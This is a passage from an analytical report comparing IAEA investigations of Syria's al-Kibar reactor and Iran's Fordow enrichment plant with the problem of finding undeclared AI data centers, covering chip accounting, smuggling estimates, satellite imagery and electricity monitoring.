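Syria said the uranium particles came from the Israeli missiles. Some munitions do contain uranium, but weapons makers use depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment that has much less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The particles at al-Kibar had the natural proportion. The IAEA also found that their shape and their distribution over the site made an origin in munitions improbable. It thought Syria's other suggestion, that the particles had drifted in through the air, was improbable too. Israel gave the agency no information about its weapons, which would have helped settle the question.

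Still, the uranium particles were hard to explain, because the original allegation was that nobody had yet put nuclear material into the reactor. The agency admitted that it could not determine where the particles came from. They showed a connection to nuclear work and made it more likely that Syria had undeclared uranium somewhere, but they could not show that the building was a reactor.

The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel. Either could have come from a reactor of this kind, but the graphite particles were too small to test for purity, and the types of steel also had non-nuclear uses.

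The agency had better evidence from the water supply. Inspectors saw all the river pumps running and calculated that the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria had said the building was connected with missiles, but a building for that purpose would need far less water. Syria had also argued that the area's electricity supply was too weak for a reactor. But there was enough electricity to run the pumps, which alone used a significant fraction of what such a reactor would need.

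The agency also judged from the building's layout, materials and openings that Syria was unlikely to have assembled, stored or launched missiles there. Images from two governments, taken soon after the bombing tore the roof off, showed structures that matched a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. Because those governments had already accused Syria, the inspectors bought their own radar image of the ruins. Its resolution was limited, but it was consistent with the other images.

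Syria's purchases were suggestive but weaker evidence. Between 2002 and 2006, its atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the building was gone, the commission stopped the deliveries and never collected the remainder, although hospitals would presumably still have needed it. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use. Syria also described its attempts to buy graphite and pumping equipment as civilian, and again supplied no documents.

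Environmental sampling worked much better when Syria cooperated. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found unexpected uranium particles at the country's small declared research reactor. Syria first blamed reference materials or a transport container, but further sampling supported neither explanation. It then admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it, using yellowcake (a concentrate of uranium ore) from a pilot plant at Homs. In April 2011 inspectors visited the plant, took samples, talked to the researchers, and found nothing that contradicted the new account. Accounting for tens of grams at a declared site had taken the agency nearly three years, and it still did not know where the fuel for al-Kibar was.

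### The finding of "very likely"

On 24 May 2011 the IAEA reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In a footnote on its standard of proof, the agency said it had accepted since the early years of safeguards that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible, and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information.

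The inspectors had one advantage over the Western visitors to Biopreparat, who had to show what the work there was for. Syria could legally build a reactor, but it had to tell the IAEA about it while still planning it. The agency therefore had to establish only what the building was, not whether Syria wanted a bomb.

In June the agency's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its obligations and refer it to the Security Council. The Council took no action. Some specialists were never persuaded, including Yousry Abushady, a former IAEA inspector who argued for years that the building could not have been a gas-cooled graphite reactor.

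By then the civil war had begun, and attention turned to the missing fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) responded to press speculation about Marj al-Sultan, near Damascus, where somebody had gradually removed a large orchard for no apparent reason. There were signs of equipment there that could have made nuclear fuel. But when the war broke out, the IAEA had no specific information about where the fuel was, and nobody was known to have seen any. In its 2011 report, the agency had declined to assess the three related sites.

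### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three related sites in 2024, a few months before it collapsed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the board in September 2025 that samples from one site contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel (Arms Control Today, 2025). The particles were still detectable 17 years after the strike. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) places the 2024 sampling at al-Kibar itself, but Grossi's statement is the better authority.

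The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, met Grossi in June 2025 and promised unrestricted access (Kroepke, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*, 2025). In August 2026 Grossi went to al-Kibar, where the Syrians were digging up the remains in coordination with the agency. Inspectors returned on 29 August and confirmed that the newly uncovered cooling system was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported this finding from the agency's confidential report of 1 September.

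"Consistent with" is cautious wording, but the excavation was only part of the evidence. Murphy (2026) writes in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, a Reuters story on the same report, that Syria had now given the agency design information for the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and the place that stored the fuel. Syria was formally declaring a reactor it had denied for 18 years. The new government may have reasons to blame the old one, but it could hardly have invented the buried cooling works. The EU (2026) summarized the result as a gas-cooled graphite reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon, which matched the original allegation.

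The report also described what the three related sites were for. One was for converting uranium or making fuel, and another was for temporarily storing construction material. The third also stored construction material, and Syria had planned reprocessing activities there. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, so this finding bears on what the Americans could not establish in 2008. The plans make a weapons purpose more likely, although they do not prove that Syria had begun to design a bomb. Grossi said that intentions "cannot be judged" but called the reactor a very serious proliferation concern, according to Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The reactor was almost complete when Israel bombed it. Only the fuel had yet to be loaded, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce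 weapons* (2026).

### The fuel that nobody had found

On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA to disclose nuclear material at an undeclared site. Grossi and a team of inspectors went there in August. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the site was outside Damascus, hundreds of kilometers from the reactor, and that the team also visited a separate store of graphite. In ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), Grossi says they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and that they found boxes scattered everywhere.

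Grossi at first spoke of a few tons, but the full count came to about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* lists 55 tonnes of fuel rods, with the rest scrap and waste. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 8,000 rods weighing some 50 tonnes, and the IAEA had estimated that al-Kibar's core was about the same size, with 843 fuel channels. Syria therefore seems to have made roughly one full load of fuel, which it could have started putting into the reactor within months of the Israeli strike, if not sooner.

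News accounts disagree about the date of the find. The summary that Arab News attached to AP's *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) puts it in August 2024 and in Deir ez-Zor. This must be a mistake, probably a confusion with the sampling of 2024, because Assad was still in power that August and still denying everything. AFP's *UN atomic watchdog says found tons of nuclear material at Syria site* (2026) reports that Syria's foreign minister, at a press conference with Grossi, dated the disclosure letter to July 2026, and AP's full story puts inspectors at the site in August 2026.

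The fuel stayed out of inspectors' reach for almost 19 years after Israel found and destroyed the reactor. Anyone who believed Syria was building a reactor could work out that it needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and that a nearly finished reactor probably had fuel ready or on the way. But this did little to show where the fuel was. Stored uranium doesn't need the nearby water, large building and strong electricity supply that a reactor does. The metal is so dense that all 73 tonnes, packed solid, would take up less than four cubic meters, and natural uranium is too weakly radioactive to detect from a distance. Syria could move it by truck and wall it up in almost any kind of building.

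Inspectors learned of the store from Syria, but foreign intelligence services may have known about it first. Eight days before Grossi announced the find, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Israeli officials as saying they had been watching a place called Site 99 for two years, and that Assad's government had kept material from the al-Kibar project there. Israel bombed the site's entrances soon after Assad fell. The United States later raised the matter with the new Syrian government, whose officials said they had not known about any nuclear material. Nobody has officially confirmed that Site 99 is the store outside Damascus, though the dates and descriptions fit well. If it is, Syria's letter was less spontaneous than the foreign minister's phrase "of our own free will" suggests, and intelligence agencies had again known about a Syrian site well before the inspectors did.

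They may also have been wrong about what was in it. An American official told Axios that Site 99 held yellowcake and leftovers from al-Kibar. Inspectors found finished fuel rods, which are several manufacturing steps closer than yellowcake to use in a reactor. An outside service can watch a building for years and still misjudge its contents, so the agency weighed and counted the material itself and then installed cameras.

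The store was less dangerous than it would have been in 2007, because natural uranium metal cannot fuel a bomb directly and Syria no longer had a reactor to turn it into plutonium. But a government that wanted to try again would already have had the fuel. Israel had destroyed the reactor, which was the hardest part of the project to hide, but the fuel remained and was the easiest part to hide.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board considered a resolution from Arab states that recognized Syria's progress. Al-Monitor's *UN watchdog formally ends probe into Assad-era nuclear sites* (2026) reports that a vote then closed the investigation. The agency was still waiting for the results of samples from two other sites, where inspectors had found no nuclear material or equipment on 19 August. It has also not explained where the uranium came from, and Britain's statement to the board, *Syria* (Farrey,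 2026), asks for further reports on this. Syria made the reactor's fuel itself, but that does not show who supplied the ore concentrate, or yellowcake. The pilot plant at Homs is a doubtful source for so much, since inspectors saw only hundreds of kilograms there in 2004.

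## Finding Iran's second enrichment plant at Fordow

Unlike Syria, where inspectors had little to visit apart from a small research reactor, Iran had a large enrichment plant at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored the uranium with seals and cameras. Inspectors made 31 unannounced visits there between March 2007 and November 2009, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). For most of that period, Iran was building a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom. The agency learned of it in September 2009, when Iran disclosed it in a letter.

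Natanz had also been secret until 2002. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials said they had expected Iran to build another hidden plant because inspectors at Natanz would notice any attempt to make uranium for a bomb, and expelling them would reveal Iran's plans. Close inspection of a declared site can therefore give a state that wants to cheat a reason to build a secret one.

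### What 3,000 centrifuges can do

Fordow had room for about 3,000 gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move toward the wall and leave the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, where each stage feeds the next. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent.

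Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Reactor-grade uranium, enriched to 3.5 percent uranium-235, has about 28, so a plant that starts with it begins with four-fifths of the unwanted uranium-238 already removed.

Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units. Iran estimated that it had made 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at Natanz in just under a year, and about 3,900 centrifuges were running there at the end of that period. This implies roughly half a unit per centrifuge per year, so 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow would do about 3,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 units a year.

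| Task | Starting material | Work per kilogram | Total work | Time at Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes of reactor fuel at 3.5 percent | Natural uranium | 3.6 units | 72,000 units | 48 years |
| 25 kg of bomb material at 90 percent | Natural uranium | 170 units | 4,250 units | 2.8 years |
| 25 kg of bomb material at 90 percent | Uranium at 3.5 percent | 54 units | 1,350 units | 11 months |

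Twenty tonnes is roughly a year's fuel for a large power reactor, and 25 kilograms is roughly what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. The work per kilogram comes from the standard formula, assuming the waste contains 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the first two rows and 0.7 percent in the third. Real cascades lose some material and take time to start up, so these figures are rough.

They agree with the American officials' view that the plant made no commercial sense but was the right size for "a bomb or two a year". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* disputes the second point. It argues that Fordow was too small to be much use for either reactor fuel or bombs, whether on its own or as a backup for Natanz, and that Iran probably planned more plants like it. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) notes that another research group,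 the Institute for Science and International Security, put the possible output of weapon-grade uranium at up to twice the federation's figure. Even at that higher output, Fordow would need more than 20 years to make one year's fuel for a large reactor.

The 11-month route also needed about 800 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent. Natanz had made enough by October 2009, but the IAEA was monitoring that uranium with seals and cameras. Iran would have had to take it in view of the inspectors or make more at another secret site. Monitoring at Natanz therefore made Fordow harder to use, even though it could not reveal that Fordow existed.

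### When Iran began building

In a letter dated 28 October 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it had prepared protected sites for various organizations because of threats of military attack. It said its Atomic Energy Organization had asked for one as a backup for Natanz, received Fordow in the second half of 2007 and then started building.

Satellite images suggested that construction started earlier. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) compared commercial images from 2000 to 2009, and *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) added one from June 2006.

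| Date | What the pictures show |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| June 2004 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of earth |
| March 2005 and January 2006 | Little change |
| 10 June 2006 | No construction activity |
| Mid-June 2007 | Large amounts of building material beside the entrances |
| January 2009 | Much more construction and digging |
| September 2009 | Covers over the entrances and a new excavation |

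The IAEA had bought its own images and told Iran they showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006 onward. The stocks of material in June 2007 mean that the start date Iran gave was at least several weeks too late, and possibly about a year. Iran also contradicted itself. Its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said his organization took over a military ammunition dump in 2008 and only then began work on the plant, according to Inter Press Service's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats*.

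The pictures could show when the first tunnels were dug, but not why. In 2009 Brannan thought these tunnels were probably unrelated to enrichment, and that Iran had later chosen Fordow from its many existing tunnels. This was consistent with Iran's account that it had reused a military site.

Brannan's institute changed its view after Israel seized a large collection of Iranian nuclear papers in 2018. In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker matched a photograph and tunnel diagrams from those papers to the site. They conclude that Iran began building there as early as 2002, under the code name Al Ghadir. The project belonged to the Amad Plan, a program to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. A draft order would have made the Defense Ministry responsible for enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent, the fast route in the table.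 One document gives the expected output as enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

This is good evidence of the site's purpose in the early 2000s but weaker evidence of its purpose in 2009, because Iran reorganized the Amad Plan in 2003 and the archive does not cover what happened to the plant afterwards. For the later period, Albright and his colleagues rely on what inspectors saw on their first visit, in October 2009. One of the two centrifuge halls had piping that suited low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were removing the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades.

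Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger heating equipment. Some inspectors doubted that people who had already installed more than 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz would make such mistakes. Highly enriched uranium has to stay in small containers, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. A cramped feed area therefore suited bomb material better than reactor fuel, and these inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting the hall.

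The IAEA's published report mentions none of this. It records that Iran gave inspectors access to every area and that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence contradicts the inspectors' suspicion and that not everyone shares it. Iran still says it designed the plant only for low-enriched uranium.

### What Western intelligence knew and why it waited

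American satellites were watching the mountain well before American analysts understood its purpose. Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that in 2006 the CIA noticed Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery there, a sign that the site held something important. Syria had avoided giving that clue at al-Kibar by leaving its reactor without visible air defenses.

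A human source seems to have explained what the tunnels were for. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a New York Times story, reports that Western agencies had thought the site was for military storage. In April 2008 Britain told Israel and other allies that it was an enrichment plant. Unnamed officials identified the source as Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defense minister whom Iran executed in January 2023. Britain has never confirmed this. Akbari's family denies that he was a spy, and in a recorded message he said that Iran had forced him to confess.

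Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said the agency had known about the plant for three years but reached high confidence only in 2009. These accounts are consistent if the CIA knew of a suspicious tunnel in 2006, had an explanation for it in 2008 and had a solid case in 2009. They fit less well with the White House officials' claim that they had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". If Albright and his colleagues are right, Western agencies did not learn of the original weapons project until 2018.

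The officials gave two reasons for not telling the IAEA sooner. A tunnel in early construction could have many uses, so they waited until enough was built to rule out most of them. They also wanted a case that other governments would believe, which was sensible after the failure over Iraq. They said experience had taught them how solid the evidence for so serious a charge must be.

Iran had just agreed to talks on 1 October, and a Western diplomat quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* feared that disclosing the plant would look like an attempt to wreck the talks. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that the allies had intended to raise the plant early in any dialogue.

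The delay in telling the IAEA about Fordow turned out to do little harm, because inspectors found no centrifuges there when they first visited. But for more than a year, the agency was judging Iran's declarations without information that several of its member states had.

Iran was the first to tell the IAEA, sending it a short letter on 21 September 2009 about a new "pilot" enrichment plant. American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the agency on 24 September, and the three countries' leaders announced the discovery the next day. White House officials said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret, but would not say how.

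In *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up*, the American journalist and historian Gareth Porter (2009) rejected the claim that the United States had caught Iran hiding the plant. He later pointed to official questions and answers from the day of the announcement, in which the US government wrote "We do not know" in response to a question about why Iran had revealed the site. Porter suggested that Iran revealed it because it felt less threatened than it had in 2007.

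Porter was right that the public evidence about Iran's motive was thin. The timing still favors the American explanation, since Iran had been building the plant for at least two years and told the IAEA about it only four days before the announcement. Disclosing the plant first also let Iran present it as a civilian project it had reported voluntarily.

### The dispute over the reporting deadline

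Iran argued that it had reported the plant early under Code 3.1, which sets the deadline for telling the IAEA about a new nuclear facility. The original version required design information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a state could spend years building a plant in secret and still report it on time. The modified version requires a report as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003, after Natanz was exposed, but on 29 March 2007 it told the agency it was going back to the original.

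Iran planned to open Fordow in 2011. Under the original rule, it could have waited to disclose the plant until about six months before the uranium arrived, and Salehi said Iran had another year before it had to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*.

Porter argues that Iran went back to the old rule because it feared an attack. The United States had sent a second aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf and had begun a large naval exercise there two days before Iran's notice. An Iranian politician said at the time that the Americans might misuse information about nuclear sites. Design information could help an attacker choose targets, so this explanation is believable. But fear of attack would also have given Iran a reason to hide a plant meant for weapons.

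The two sides also disagreed about when Iran had decided to build the plant. The American officials said construction had begun before March 2007, so Iran had broken the rule even if it was free to withdraw from it later. In response, Porter cited a November 2007 estimate in which US intelligence agencies judged that Iran's secret enrichment work had probably not restarted by the middle of that year. A source who knew the full text told him the estimate cited no evidence of a second site.

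Brannan's images could not show whether work began before or after Iran's notice, because they put the start between 10 June 2006 and mid-June 2007, and the notice falls inside that period. The archive, which became public nine years after Porter wrote, makes his timeline much harder to defend. It also shows why the intelligence estimate was weak support for his argument, since American analysts could easily have missed a plant that Iran was hiding.

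The IAEA did not need to settle the date, because it held that Iran could not drop the modified rule on its own. Even a decision in late 2007 would have required a prompt report, so Iran's silence until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations". I find no good answer to this in Iran's published case.

 A deadline that a state can cancel by letter would give inspectors very little protection.

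Peter Crail, an analyst quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom*, called Iran's argument a possible loophole: a state could build in secret and, if somebody exposed the plant, say that its report was not yet due. An early deadline removes that excuse, because a half-built plant that nobody has reported is then already a violation. (The draft AI agreement, with its chip register that states update every 90 days, could leave a similar but much shorter gap.)

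### What inspectors found once they were inside

On 26 and 27 October 2009, inspectors examined all of Fordow, photographed the pipes and took environmental samples. They confirmed that it had space for 16 cascades and that its design matched what several governments had told them. Iran said that some of the equipment had come from Natanz. Inspectors had been visiting Natanz throughout, but their seals and cameras covered nuclear material and installed machines, not every pipe that left the site. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, so it no longer had to report on its manufacture of centrifuge equipment.

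The agency asked to see the original drawings and meet the designers and project manager so it could check the dates Iran had given. It also warned that the late disclosure had made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

Regular inspection later caught a much smaller deception. By January 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow in two linked cascades of a newer centrifuge, the IR-6. Inspectors arrived unannounced on 21 January and found that Iran had connected the cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. These connections help determine how highly a plant can enrich uranium. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapon grade.

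Iran blamed the particles on unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the process. The IAEA later said that the evidence was not inconsistent with this and that it had no further questions at that stage. The particles did not prove that Iran had tried to make bomb material, but the undeclared change to the pipes was itself a breach. Inspectors could detect that change by comparing the pipes with Iran's declaration, but no satellite could have seen it.

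Inspectors could also quickly report changes in what the plant was making. On 5 December 2024, Iran began feeding the two linked cascades with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of less than 5 percent, which would greatly increase its output of 60 percent material. The IAEA told its members the next day (Albright and Burkhard, *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*).

### Fordow after the strikes of June 2025

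Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them, including Fordow, on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) gives an outside estimate of the centrifuges lost at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check it on the ground.

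Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran ended the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of the United* (2026), dated 4 June, reported that the agency had no access to Fordow and no information from Iran about the plant's condition. Iran says the attacks and continuing threats make normal inspection impossible.

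Satellites are again the main source of information about Fordow. In February 2026 the agency saw activity there but could not tell what it was for, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* described images that showed no sign of repairs at the site.

As of the IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA also cannot account for the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium that it estimates Iran had before the strikes. With further enrichment, that would be enough for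 about ten bombs, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*.

Iran has a fourth enrichment plant, which inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant, located at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran had again stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, so the agency had no early design information.

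## Finding an undeclared data center

Inspectors at least know that Iran's fourth enrichment plant exists, but under an AI agreement they might not know about a hidden data center at all. It could also be very small, since a cluster just above the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s would fit in a back room.

Even a small cluster needs chips, a building, cooling and a steady supply of electricity, all of which leave traces. A verifier would probably start with methods that cover a whole country at once and end with visits to particular buildings.

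| Method | What it can reveal | Where it weakens | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips that nobody has declared | When the missing number is smaller than the error in the totals | UNSCOM's material balance for growth medium |
| Satellite and infrared images | Buildings with heavy cooling and power equipment | Below about 10 megawatts (MW) | The search for al-Kibar |
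| Electricity records | Heavy use around the clock | When a cluster shares a meter with a much larger user or has its own power source | The IAEA's calculations from al-Kibar's pumps and power supply |
| Suppliers, permits and people | Purchases, construction and staff | When few people know about the site | UNSCOM's inquiries to suppliers, and Pasechnik's defection |
| Inspection | The chips themselves | When there are too many buildings to visit | Surprise inspections in Iraq |

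### Accounting for the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their records are a good place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could draw up a material balance by adding up all the chips produced and subtracting those in declared data centers, in storage or destroyed, and then ask states about the rest.

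Nobody has yet done this with full access to company records. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, has made a start using chip makers' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten give these totals from its work:

| AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million |
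| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million |

They expect that further work could trace many of the chips in the last two groups, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Tracing is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, so Epoch AI keeps a separate database of data centers. When it began in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *AI data centers* put the share at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December Epoch AI had raised it to 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the central estimate is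 right, just over half of the world's capacity is in buildings that the database does not list. Most of that unlisted capacity is probably not hidden, since no agreement yet requires anyone to declare it.

A chip balance would have to be much more precise than UNSCOM's. Iraq could not account for 17 of its 39 tons of growth medium, a gap too large to blame on poor bookkeeping. An error of just 1 percent in the world's chip total would be about 200,000 chips, ten times as many as a very large secret training run might need. Errors of that size are easy to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a working data center.

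An official inspectorate could do better because each chip can carry its own serial number. An AI inspector could ask to see a particular chip, whereas UNSCOM could only ask Iraq about tons of powder.

### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then gives some idea of how many chips can leave the legal trade unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

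Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips had been diverted. For the first, it took publicly alleged diversions of about 280,000 H100-equivalents, adjusted them for doubtful claims and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. The first assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips. Nobody has measured that rate, and the figure comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

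Two cases account for most of the alleged total. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers holding only about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it does not show where the missing processors went, just as the gaps in Iraq's accounts did not show where its missing items went. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising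 Senate hearing*). The Justice Department is still investigating.

The other case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the company and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* summarizes the allegations, which include using forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If they are true, auditors counted dummies as real servers, much as a nuclear inspector might count drums of sand as uranium. To detect such dummies, inspectors would need to check serial numbers and test some of the machines.

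Investigators can also trace chips through trade records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese procurement records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought. It also identified 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These numbers are tiny compared with 660,000. Investigators can use such records to identify routes and buyers, but they can't reliably estimate the total from them.

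Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states under an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Those include the smuggled chips, and China's own government may not know where all of them are.

### Satellite and infrared images

A large data center is easy to spot from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual signs: a very large building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with large fans. A similar building with only truck bays around it is more likely to be a warehouse. Analysts can see most of these features in commercial satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters.

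Overhead images work well for checking claims about a known site, as they did in Iraq and Syria. In April 2025, a company building a data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was not nearly complete until August. Permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35.

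The Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may be unable to pick out even very large data centers without already knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s. They base this on a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

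The two judgments are more compatible than they look, because software that recognizes a data center in a test image may still raise thousands of false alarms across a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The threshold makes physical sense because cooling equipment changes with size:

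| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts (kW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

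The smallest of these facilities fits in a 12-meter shipping container. But even a facility below the satellite threshold could break the draft agreement. Running at 40 percent of their top speed in a low-precision number format, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half.

Infrared satellites might help, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal pictures with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that data centers would show up at this resolution but leaves the idea to future research. Heat is harder to interpret than a cooling tower, since factories and bakeries produce it too. A site might also release its heat somewhere a satellite wouldn't look. Al-Kibar, for example, would have sent its heat into the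 Euphrates.

### Electricity records

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller clusters than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined how well American utilities could find such clusters when developers use them for distributed training. In this method, developers divide a run among separate clusters, which each train a copy of the model and periodically exchange updates.

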